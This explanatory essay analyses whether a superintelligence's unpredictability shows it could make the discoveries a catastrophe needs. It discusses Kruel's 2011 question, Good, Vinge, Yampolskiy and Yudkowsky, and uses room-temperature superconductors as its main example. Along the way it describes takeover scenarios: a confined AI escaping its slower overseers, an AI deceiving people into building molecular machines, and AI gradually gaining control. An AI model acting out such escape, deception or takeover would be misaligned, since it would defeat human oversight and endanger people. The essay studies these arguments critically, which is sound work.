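# Does the unpredictability of a superintelligence show that it could find what a catastrophe requires?

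## The claim that a superintelligence is unpredictable, and the question it raised

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People have argued since the 1960s about what would happen if someone built one. One argument for expecting catastrophe is roughly that we cannot foresee what such a system would discover, so it could discover whatever it needs to harm us. In November 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel responded by asking how the system itself would know what it could come up with.

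The exchange concerns only one of several arguments that a superintelligence would be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, warns among other things that a system whose aims differ from ours could overpower us, and that the people who control the system could seize power. Neither worry has to depend on our failure to foresee what a machine will invent, so both would remain even if Kruel were right.

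In 2011 a fairly small group of people argued about this on the internet. AI systems in 2026 make discoveries that experts did not expect, and governments and laboratories now debate superintelligence as a practical matter. One part of Kruel's essay is out of date, where he asked why nobody had yet seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone. A reader later commented below the essay that this had since happened.

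### Good's explosion

The starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers mostly say "superintelligence", and usually require it to surpass humans at nearly all intellectual tasks rather than all of them.

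Good's argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity can design a better machine than they could. That better machine is in turn a better designer. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

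Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. Each machine might improve on the one before it by half or by a hundredth, and the next step might take a day or ten years. This period of improvement is called "takeoff", and a very quick one is called a "hard" takeoff. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has done much to spread concern about superintelligence, held a long written debate over whether an AI could improve itself that quickly. The debate was informal, as was nearly everything else on the subject. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, remarked that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones, and quoted a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg that found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". So when Kruel wrote, the case for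 an intelligence explosion was a plausible verbal argument with no agreed mathematics behind it.

### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the best-known form of the claim that we could not see past the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He first presented it in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. He expected technology to create such intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He called the event the Singularity, the point at which people must discard their old models because smarter-than-human minds drive what happens.

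Vinge had two reasons for thinking that prediction fails there, though he does not number them or keep them very far apart.

One is speed. In natural selection, traits are tested in the world itself, by whether the animals that have them live or die. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, which by Vinge's estimate lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. If machines ran such simulations much faster still, the period that followed would be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Developments that people had expected over the next million years might arrive within the next century.

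The other reason is a difference in kind. Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. He suggests imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of living would give it any human insight. If not, then more time alone does not get a mind from one level to the next, and a strongly superhuman mind would be about as far beyond us as we are beyond the dog. Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he thinks it is the right thing to reason about and complains that much speculation assumes the weak kind.

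Vinge's most quoted phrase, the "opaque wall across the future", is about science-fiction writers, a narrower subject than its later use suggests. These writers tell specific stories about what technology may do, and Vinge reports that more and more of them found their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable, and soon. They could once set such fantasies millions of years ahead, but by 1993 even an empire spanning the planets of one solar system seemed to belong to minds beyond ours. This is weak evidence, since the difficulty may come from the novelists' own limits. But it makes clear that the kind of prediction Vinge had in mind was the detailed story.

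Vinge continues to make broader predictions throughout the essay. He holds that no government could stop progress towards the Singularity, because each advance in automation gives such a large advantage that a ban would only hand it to somebody else. He also holds that confinement would fail. He asks the reader to imagine being locked at home, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times slower. He argues that over a period of years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Vinge does not say how, and bases his confidence on the ratio of the two speeds. He makes this argument about the weak kind of superhumanity, the kind we can imagine being.

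Vinge also does not argue that the new minds would be dangerous because they would be unpredictable. He lists human extinction as one possible outcome, and he argues that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees, and that any rules strict enough to bind it would leave it weaker than unbound rivals, which competition would then favour. Later writers inferred the danger from the unpredictability.

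He also said that this might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people at the time believed, he wrote, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, computers would become powerful but their performance would then level off, because people could not automate the design work needed for further gains.

### Three uses of one word

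"Singularity" has had at least three meanings, and people often switch between them when arguing about it. The oldest is accelerating progress. Vinge takes it from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, without superhuman minds, but said that he himself considered such minds the essence of the singularity.

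"Singularity" is also used to mean runaway self-improvement. *Intelligence explosion*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a site for people in the effective altruism movement, gives it as another name for an AI's rapid rise to superhuman ability through improving itself. This usage applies Vinge's term to Good's idea. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, a restatement on the physicist Michael Nielsen's website, describes three steps and uses "Singularity" only for the last: people build computers of at least human intelligence, the computers rapidly raise their own intelligence, and the world changes until it is unrecognisable.

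The meanings describe things that need not occur together. Progress could keep accelerating for a century with people in charge throughout. A machine could improve itself quickly and still do things that people forecast fairly well. And a superintelligence that engineers built over decades, with no explosion, might still have plans they could not anticipate. Kruel's question is about this last possibility, the failure of foresight, and this report uses "Singularity" in Vinge's sense from here on.

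### Kruel's question

Kruel posted as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a community blog where many members took the risk from superintelligent AI very seriously. He was an amateur, as he acknowledged, but he was unusually diligent about asking experts. According to LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, in 2011 he began sending a fixed set of questions to researchers, including Shane Legg, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Nils Nilsson and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He asked by what year they expected AI to be as good as humans at science and engineering, how likely such a system was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, and how likely human extinction was as a result. *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from the Icelandic AI institute IIIM, introduced him as a "self-proclaimed transhumanist and skeptic".

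In mid-November 2011 Kruel published two connected posts. The first, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, disputed a claim he attributed to people around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that worked on the problem. The claim was that many separate lines of reasoning led to catastrophe, so only one of them needed to be right. Kruel gave the example of Mary, who will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a coffee machine. Any one of these reasons is enough, but she also needs money, the shop has to be open, and she has to be a person rather than a dog. He thought the many routes to disaster likewise shared a few assumptions that their defenders had not examined, chiefly that an AI could improve itself explosively.

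The second post, Kruel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), reports a "basic argument" for risk from superhuman intelligence, which is that "we don't know what it could possibl[y] come up with". Kruel adds that this is also why people call it a Singularity. He then wonders why nobody asks "how a superhuman intelligence knows what it could possibl[y] come up with".

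Kruel raises the question only as an aside, in an essay that also covers the energy efficiency of birds and the absence of visible aliens. The next paragraph turns to human achievement and to Einstein, who in Kruel's view was lucky to be born when the time was ripe, and the surrounding pages argue that luck plays a large part in any real novelty. The question is still the most interesting part of the essay. Kruel asks what the machine knows about its own future discoveries, which the risk argument, as he reports it, does not address, since it is based on what we do not know about the machine.

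Kruel had said that nobody asked his question. A week later, another LessWrong post, *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, tried to collect and answer the existing objections. His question is not among the thirteen it lists, which include the objections that there are hard limits to how intelligent a machine can get, that learning takes experience and therefore time, and that no small set of insights would raise an AI's abilities across the board. In the comments, Kruel recommended his own two posts and said his criticisms were better than those of the prominent technology figures quoted in the post. Another commenter replied that this meant little, given the arguments collected so far.

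The essay's overall claim is modest. One reader told Kruel that he seemed to be disputing how highly the risk was ranked, suggested a title about low priority, and later noted that the title had changed. Kruel doubted that the evidence put the probability of an intelligence explosion well above one per cent. He fully agreed that an AI would not care about humans unless someone had made it care. Another reader objected that an AI with a good model of the world and some goals could be extremely destructive without improving itself. Kruel's doubts about an intelligence explosion do not answer that objection.

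### Unknown unknowns, search spaces and targets

Kruel opens with a passage from a February 2002 press briefing by Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, who distinguished known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A known unknown is a question that somebody has asked and nobody has answered, such as the melting point of a newly made compound. An unknown unknown is a possibility that nobody has yet thought of. In 1850 no chemist could have asked which elements are radioactive, because no chemist had the idea of radioactivity.

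Whether a possibility is an unknown unknown depends on whose knowledge is in question. A possibility that no human has thought of might be a routine idea to a superintelligence, an open question that it can state and work on, or something that has never occurred to it either. The phrase "we cannot foresee what it would discover" covers all three cases, and Kruel's question is about the third. Yudkowsky later argued, in the summary that came with his 2013 paper, *New report*, that a superintelligence makes surprises likelier because a smarter mind would deliberately seek out and exploit the flaws and gaps in our current knowledge. That explains why it would look where we have not, but leaves open how much there is to find.

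The search space is the set of candidate designs, proofs or plans that would have to contain a solution. The target is the discovery that a given scenario needs the system to make, described by what it must do. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI that starts with both a space to search and a criterion of success. The AI uses powerful heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find structure in the space of possible solutions, and keeps searching until it has one that meets the criterion.

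Kruel discusses a scenario in which an AI works out advanced nanotechnology and tricks people into building a molecular assembler, a machine that makes things by placing molecules. The target is a design for a working assembler, and the search space is the range of molecular machines that physics allows. People can argue about whether such a machine is possible, how many designs the AI would have to try, and what experiments it would need. Kruel expected his opponents to fall back, if nanotechnology failed them, on "something we haven't even thought about". "But what, magic?" he asked. The jibe is partly unfair, because people have often encountered real things they had not thought about. But the fallback changes the argument, because his opponents would still be specifying what the discovery must accomplish without naming any set of candidates to search.

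## The argument from unpredictability to danger, step by step

Kruel reported the argument in one sentence, so anyone who wants to test it has to fill in the steps. Written out, the inference from unpredictability goes roughly like this:

1. We cannot foresee what a superintelligence would discover.
2. So we cannot rule out any discovery.
3. So it could make the discoveries that a catastrophe needs.
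4. So it is dangerous.

Premise 1 is fairly plausible, at least for the details of what the system would find. None of the three steps that follow is valid as it stands.

### Two meanings of "could"

We can rule some things out even when we can't foresee what will happen. For example, we don't know how the next world chess championship will go, but we know that nobody will win it by moving a bishop like a knight. Physics and chemistry allow similar exclusions. *Strong uncontainability*, a LessWrong entry about agents whose plans we could not recognise as good even if we saw them, notes that we know chemistry well enough to believe that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. A defender can repair premise 2 by weakening it to "there are many discoveries we cannot rule out", which is true and is the version worth discussing.

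The step to premise 3 has a worse problem, because "could" changes its meaning. Premise 2 is about what humans know, while premise 3 is about what a machine is able to do. Suppose a family has a locked drawer and nobody remembers what is in it. For all they know, it holds a passport, but it doesn't follow that a locksmith could get a passport out of it. That depends on the locksmith's skill and on what is actually in the drawer.

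If the step were valid, it would also have the odd consequence that the machine becomes more powerful as its observers know less, because people who know less can rule out less. Someone who had never studied chemistry could not rule out a recipe for gold, so by this reasoning they would have to conclude that the machine could make gold.

The last step, from power to danger, needs a premise about what the system would want or what people would use it for. Many chemists could make a nerve agent and do not. Most arguments for danger supply such a premise separately, and Kruel accepted one version of it, so the dispute is mainly about premise 3. (How much weight a possibility deserves in an estimate of risk, when nobody can exclude it, is a different question from whether a machine has the power to realise it.)

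### Four conditions for success

Premise 3 requires at least four things of a particular target. The target has to exist, meaning that some material, proof or plan does what the scenario requires. The system has to be able to reach it with the data, equipment and time it has. The system also has to be able to recognise the target when it finds it. Finally, the system has to be able to make the target and use it.

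A harmless example is easier to think about than a weapon, so suppose a superintelligence sets out to find a superconductor that works at room temperature, about 300 kelvin, and at ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry electric current with no resistance below some critical temperature, and physicists have wanted for decades to find one that works under these conditions.

Nobody knows whether such a material exists. In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. The highest temperature at which one is known to superconduct at ordinary pressure is 39 K, in magnesium diboride. In *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, Gao (2025) used calculations to estimate how much higher that temperature could go. Fundamental laws do not confine conventional superconductivity to low temperatures, but Gao judged it "extremely unlikely"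 at room temperature and ordinary pressure, and concluded that two hydrogen-rich compounds, Li₂AgH₆ and Li₂AuH₆, are probably close to the practical limit.

The prospects for room-temperature superconductivity are better under enormous pressure. *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists* (2026) treats the discovery of phases that are stable only at ultrahigh pressure as a demonstration that it is possible. This is an existence proof, which is evidence that something is possible because an instance of it already exists. But it doesn't show that a material could superconduct at both room temperature and ordinary pressure, which is what the searcher is looking for.

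Physicists do not yet understand how copper-oxide superconductors work, so Gao's estimate does not cover them. Researchers in Utrecht, Leiden and Munich recently measured one of these materials and found that its electrons pair up far more strongly than its critical temperature would suggest, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Strong electron pairs offer new hope for room-temperature superconductivity*. Cadena 3's *Un avance en superconductividad podría acercar la electricidad sin resistencia* quotes Ingmar Swart, one of the research leaders, who said that room-temperature superconductivity would be completely out of reach if such pairs could not survive at room temperature. However, the team took its measurements under extreme cooling. Superconductivity also requires the pairs to move in step, and in this material they stop doing so while it is still very cold. The experiment removes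 one reason to think that no room-temperature superconductor exists, but it does not show that one does.

Whether the target is reachable depends on how one would look for it. Päivi Törmä, who leads the search consortium SuperC, says in SciTechDaily's *The Search for Room Temperature Superconductors Just Got a Huge AI Boost* that researchers have identified over 7,000 superconductors, mostly by accident, and have predicted only about 20 from theory. SuperC has now used machine learning to screen a vast number of combinations of elements, checked the best candidates with detailed calculations, and had a laboratory at Rice University make two of them. Both turned out to be superconductors. Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026) gives their critical temperatures as about 0.81 K and 0.95 K, some 299 degrees below room temperature. This is real progress, but it is little evidence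 that the method can find a room-temperature superconductor. Swart thinks nobody can search for one systematically without understanding how the warmer superconductors work. A superintelligence might well work that out, but how soon it could succeed depends greatly on whether published data would be enough or it would need years of new crystals and new measurements.

Superconductors are unusually easy to recognise. *Hunting for Room Temperature Superconductors* (2025) defines them as materials that have zero resistance and expel magnetic fields, and a laboratory can measure both properties. Even so, researchers in South Korea announced in 2023 that they had a room-temperature superconductor, and Chemical Processing's *AI Accelerates Search For Higher-Temperature Superconductors* recounts the frenzy that followed before attempts to reproduce the result failed. The measurements also require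 a sample. A system that has only a computer can only calculate a formula's properties, and the calculation is only as good as the theory behind it.

Other targets are much harder to recognise. The LessWrong entry uses the example of somebody from the tenth century looking at the blueprint for an air conditioner to show how we might fail to recognise a superintelligence's good ideas. Even if that person happened to imagine the exact design, they would not expect it to cool a house, because they would not know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. But a superintelligence would be in the same position with any design that works because of facts it has not yet learned, and could generate the right blueprint without recognising it.

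Many real materials fail the fourth condition. According to *Hunting for Room Temperature Superconductors*, a useful superconductor has to carry a large current and tolerate a strong magnetic field, and should preferably be stable, non-toxic, flexible, strong, cheap and easy to produce. The compound that held the temperature record at ordinary pressure in 2025 contains mercury, is toxic and sensitive to air, and is hard to make. Physicists have since set a new record (Irving, 2026, *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*). Whether a material is usable depends on the plan. The requirements are much less demanding for one magnet in one laboratory than for a continent's power cables.

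The premise that we cannot foresee what the system will do changes none of this. Gao's estimate, the laboratory's measurements and the price of the material are the same whether or not the searcher is predictable. A program that worked through a list of compounds in alphabetical order, with a laboratory to test each one, would have an entirely predictable method and would eventually find the superconductor if it was on the list. Even a brilliant and inscrutable system would fail if no such superconductor existed.

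One objection to this has some force. If we cannot predict a system because it is smarter than we are, then its intelligence does seem to be a reason to expect it to search better and so reach targets that we would miss. But then the reason to expect success is the system's ability, and its unpredictability is only a symptom of that ability. Things can be unpredictable for other reasons too.

### Yampolskiy's proof

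The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has offered a proof of something close to premise 1. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction and takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
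2. Then that person could make the same decisions.
3. Then that person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Arbital is a reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas. Its article *Cognitive uncontainability* gives a version of the argument that uses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the moves you predicted. This is convincing for someone sitting alone at a chessboard.

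The argument is less convincing for somebody with a computer. Anyone who has a copy of a chess program, with the same settings and no randomness, can predict its moves by running the copy first, without being as good at chess as the program in any ordinary sense. So the second and third steps hold only for people who predict without that kind of help. This exception offers little reassurance about a superintelligence, because running the copy would mean running a second superintelligence.

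The proof also treats "smarter" as a single scale, so that the smarter party is better at every decision. Real systems are more uneven. The chess program Stockfish is rated 3700, over 800 points above the human record. Yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows that it is easy to construct positions that people judge better than it does, including an obvious draw in which one side has extra pieces. Arbital points out that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. A system can be far better than us overall and still make many decisions that we could have made ourselves.

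The most serious gap is between failing to predict all of a system's decisions and failing to predict any of them. Yampolskiy refutes the supposition that a person correctly predicts every decision. It follows that the person fails to predict at least one, but they could still predict 999 in every thousand. To call the system unpredictable in general, one would need to show that the person fails to predict most decisions, or the important ones, and Yampolskiy does not attempt this in the proof. The journal version has a more careful subtitle, *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*.

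Yampolskiy concedes much of this. He accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and he quotes at length from people who think that much about a superintelligence is predictable. Bostrom expected that it would send colonising probes through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that its creators' values would determine much of what followed. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that we could make no useful predictions, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of a superintelligence advising a paperclip company. It would probably repeat much of what management consultants already recommend, such as buying good equipment, choosing cheap metals and putting factories near their materials.

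Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible, though safer AI remains possible. The weak result is somewhat relevant here, because one unforeseen decision might be enough to break a guarantee. But the conclusion also requires that the unforeseen decision might be harmful. Engineers can sometimes establish that a program will never do a certain thing without knowing what it will do. For example, a chess program that picks its moves from a list of legal ones will never move a bishop like a knight, even though its moves will surprise its opponents.

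Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given non-trivial way. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge addressed the same theorem in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a reply to a different paper. The response argues that engineers study particular programs, and the theorem does not prevent them from predicting what a particular program will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

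Even if someone fixed these problems and showed that a superintelligence's decisions were thoroughly unpredictable, that would not show whether the system would succeed. For example, nobody can predict the next output of a random number generator that picks four chemical elements out of eighty. There are about 1.6 million possible sets, before considering proportions or crystal structure. The generator might eventually print the ingredients of a room-temperature superconductor, but it would not have discovered one, because it has no way to distinguish that set from the others and would go on to print another.

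Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2008, writing that the creative unpredictability of intelligence is unlike the noise of a random number generator. Yampolskiy places the line at the head of the paper. The distinction is surely correct, but it means that one has to know already that the unpredictability is the creative kind, and the evidence for that is a record of success. Deep Blue's developers could not say which move it would make, and anyone who expected it to win did so because it played well. Vingean uncertainty is the term for expecting a smarter agent to reach its goal when one does not know how it will do so. Arbital also describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but is unpredictable because it searches a region that humans find difficult. The entry suggests that most anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things fit that description.

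### Three readings of Kruel's question

Kruel asked how a superhuman intelligence knows what it could come up with. His question might rest on any of three claims, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

He may have meant that the system cannot list its future discoveries. This is close to a truism, because a system that could write down a discovery today would already have made it. Karl Popper based a well-known argument about the course of history on much the same observation. But being unable to list discoveries in advance does not weaken the case for danger. Törmä and the other founders of SuperC later found two compounds that they could not have listed when they set it up in 2023.

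He may have meant that the system cannot know whether a target exists. This is a stronger point because it concerns the first of the four conditions, and a superintelligence that wanted a room-temperature superconductor might be as unsure as Gao is whether one exists. How unsure it would be depends on the target. People who tried to build flying machines could see birds fly, but people looking for a perpetual motion machine had no such encouragement, and no such machine was possible. Still, a searcher can find a thing without first knowing that it exists. The system's ignorance is therefore a reason to expect some of its searches to fail, but not all of them.

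The remaining possibility is that the system cannot count on a discovery when it makes plans. An AI that plans to seize power with molecular machines, and acts before it has a design for them, is gambling. Kruel's text gives this reading some support, because it makes a point about planning under uncertainty. He doubted that a perfectly rational agent would always try to make itself more intelligent, since the drawbacks of the next improvement might outweigh the benefits, and the agent might do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already had.

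One reader's reply to *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* fits this reading. If Kruel could work out that discovery is uncertain, the reader asked, why couldn't a superintelligent AI assign the possibility "the probability it deserves" and then investigate and experiment? Drug companies routinely do this. They don't know which compound will work, so they test several and wait for results before building a factory. An AI could do its research first and commit to a hostile plan only once it had found a workable one, or it could choose a plan that used existing technology.

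The reply is good, but it weakens the defender's case. An AI that has to wait for its discoveries may wait a long time, during which people may notice what it is doing, switch it off or build a rival. The defender also has to accept that the AI would be working with probabilities, as we are. Its probabilities might be much better than ours, but whether they would be high depends on the target, and the reply doesn't settle that.

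### Whether anyone argued this way

Some writers have come close to arguing from unpredictability alone, though a defender may object that no careful writer has done so. Yampolskiy's paper quotes a prediction that artificial minds will behave in ways too complex for anyone to predict, and that this makes them a potential threat to people. A *Scientific American* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Is Too Unpredictable To Behave According To Human Goals*, argues that safety tests can give only an illusion of safety, because there are infinitely many misaligned concepts that a language model may learn later. That argument is about what the system will want, whereas Kruel's opponents were talking about what it will invent, but it has a similar gap. Even if there are infinitely many things a model might learn, that does not tell us how likely it is to learn any of them.

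Among the better-known advocates, though, the complaint is largely fair. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, which answers "In some respects, but not in every respect." Yudkowsky and Soares rely on two other claims, that the system is steering towards some destination and that it steers better than we do.

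The group Kruel was arguing with did not rely on unpredictability either. The abstract of Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* starts from Good's intelligence explosion. Such an explosion would help with the second of the four conditions, since a much more capable system can reach more, but it would not add anything to the search space.

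Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructed the usual argument to look for holes in it. The argument is that superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, that the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and that they would be able to take control of the future. Unpredictability is not among these premises. But one of the grounds Grace lists for the third is that "highly destructive ideas" may be available to minds only slightly better than ours. The claim that such ideas exist and can be reached needs separate evidence. Grace notices a related gap in discussing "Headroom", the room for doing better than humans at a given task, and guesses that there is a lot of it, "but it isn't obvious". The reconstruction also includes a slower route, in which AI systems gradually accumulate money and influence until they are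 in charge. This route doesn't depend on any particular discovery, so Kruel's question hardly applies to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for the existence of one kind of target. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also on the If Anyone Builds It site, they point out that algae are solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double their numbers in less than a day, and that the ribosomes in every cell will assemble more or less any protein from the right instructions. So tiny self-copying machines are possible, because they already exist. They admit that showing something is physically possible "is no proof that engineers will be able to do it". To argue that a superintelligence could do it, they rely mainly on speed. They expect machine superintelligences to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and they doubt that the need for physical experiments would delay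 one for long. Readers can dispute these claims, and probably should dispute the one about experiments, but the claims do address what exists and what is reachable.

*Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, comes closest to this inference. It defines a domain as rich when we cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily rule out, from what we know of its workings, that someone could reach a given goal in it. It adds that people who work on safety have to assume that a smarter intelligence could seek out the tiniest loophole in their reasoning. This is a sensible rule for designers, just as someone who builds a bank vault should assume that a burglar will find any weakness it has. But the rule does not support a forecast, because our failure to prove the vault perfect does not show that it has a weakness or that the burglar will get in.

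Defenders have one piece of evidence that unforeseen options exist, which *strong uncontainability* states well. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, though they were biologically the same, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This is good evidence that important things remain to be found, but much weaker evidence about any particular thing, since people in the twentieth century also failed to find many things they looked for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists destructive technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring, including bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. People can argue about whether each of the first three exists, is reachable, and could be recognised and used.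 The unanticipated technologies have no description to check against these four conditions, so the historical record is nearly the only evidence about them.

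## Predicting that a stronger player will win without predicting its moves

In two short essays in 2008, three years before Kruel's post, Yudkowsky gave what is probably the best answer to the kind of doubt Kruel raised. We often predict where something will end up without knowing how it will get there. If we can do that with a superintelligence, those who defend the inference from unpredictability don't have to say what the system would invent. They only have to know what it is trying to achieve and that it is very good at achieving things.

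### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) starts from a puzzle about Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. Yudkowsky believes that Kasparov is better at chess than Mr. G, an imaginary grandmaster who is not in the running for the world title. But to guess either player's next move, he can only pick the best move he can find himself, so he would guess the same move for both. It is therefore not obvious what he expects to see if his belief is true.

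His answer is that the belief is about how the game ends. He thinks the game is more likely to end in a position where Kasparov has won than in a draw or a win for Mr. G. This prediction is vague because it covers a vast number of positions, but it can still turn out false.

In his other example, you are visiting a distant city and a friend who lives there drives you to the airport. You don't know which way your friend will go at each junction, but you are confident that you will arrive at the airport. If your friend lived in another part of the city, every turn might be different and you would make the same prediction. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable because we usually predict by calculating forwards from the present, as an astronomer works out where the planets will be next year from where they are now. The passenger can predict the arrival without working out the steps, or even knowing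 where the journey starts.

The chess example also shows why it matters little that a superintelligence could not list its discoveries in advance. Kasparov could not have written down his winning moves before the game began, but that was no reason to bet on Mr. G.

The other essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, makes the general point in a remark by Yudkowsky that Yampolskiy quotes, that there is "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that as a program gets smarter, we become less confident about exactly what it will do and more confident about the final result. The term is named after Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a mind of this sort. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Even if Campbell was right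 about the story, Vingean uncertainty is compatible with predicting the outcome, and the Arbital article explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

### Deep Blue and a random player

It is coherent to be surer of the result than of the moves, even though the moves decide the result. Arbital shows this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. At each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. If there are twenty legal moves and you have no idea which one Deep Blue would choose, you give each of them 5 per cent. Your forecast for the next move is then the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

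The difference is clearest after a surprising move. When RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, its random draw has probably produced a bad one, and you can expect to win sooner. When Deep Blue makes the same move, you should expect to do worse than you had thought. Deep Blue plays the move that scores highest in its calculations, so if you expected *x* and it plays *z*, then *z* scored higher than *x* and is probably stronger than you realised.

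Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish 17 to make the same point on the If Anyone Builds It website. They could not predict its moves in a game against them, but they could easily predict that it would win. They explain in a footnote that the rules of chess settle which moves lead to a win, but that neither they nor Stockfish can work out everything that follows from the rules. A surprising move from a stronger player is evidence that the weaker player missed some consequence. Someone who could calculate without limit would never be in this position, because they could work out the result from the moves.

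One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that we can't calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and nobody thinks gravity is a genius. Another reader replied that if the hole were blocked, we would expect the ball to come to rest somewhere else. By contrast, a driver who finds the road to the airport closed will usually take another road. A further reply was that somebody who knew the chance of every bounce could prove that the ball reaches the bottom, but knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict the result of his game, because we would also have to know that he is trying to win.

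A different reader thought there was nothing mysterious to explain, and compared the driver and Kasparov to a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. In all three cases, the actions vary with the circumstances to produce the same result. The reader admitted that we know exactly how a thermostat works and almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, but argued that we don't need to know, because Kasparov's "track record" shows that he can beat ordinary masters.

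### What the forecast depends on

Yudkowsky admits that the passenger has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows enough about the city to drive successfully. The passenger must believe that the friend knows the streets, but doesn't need to know any of them.

Together with the reader's point about Kasparov's record, this gives three fairly clear conditions for a sound forecast. We have to know the agent's goal. We need some reason to think the agent can reach it, such as that it has reached similar goals before or knows its environment. There also has to be a way to reach the goal. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss the third condition, presumably because nobody doubts that there is a road to the airport, but it can easily fail. A working thermostat connected to one small heater will not keep a barn at 20°C in January.

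A track record is strong evidence that an agent will succeed because it shows both that the agent has the ability and that a route to the goal exists. If your friend has driven to the airport a hundred times, your friend can drive and there is a road. But the record is only strong evidence for goals like the ones the agent has already reached. You would learn very little from those trips about whether your friend could drive to an island.

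We can sometimes predict part of what an agent will achieve without knowing its final goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine that contains superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables were an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, somebody might forecast that a superintelligence would acquire energy and computers without knowing what it ultimately wanted.

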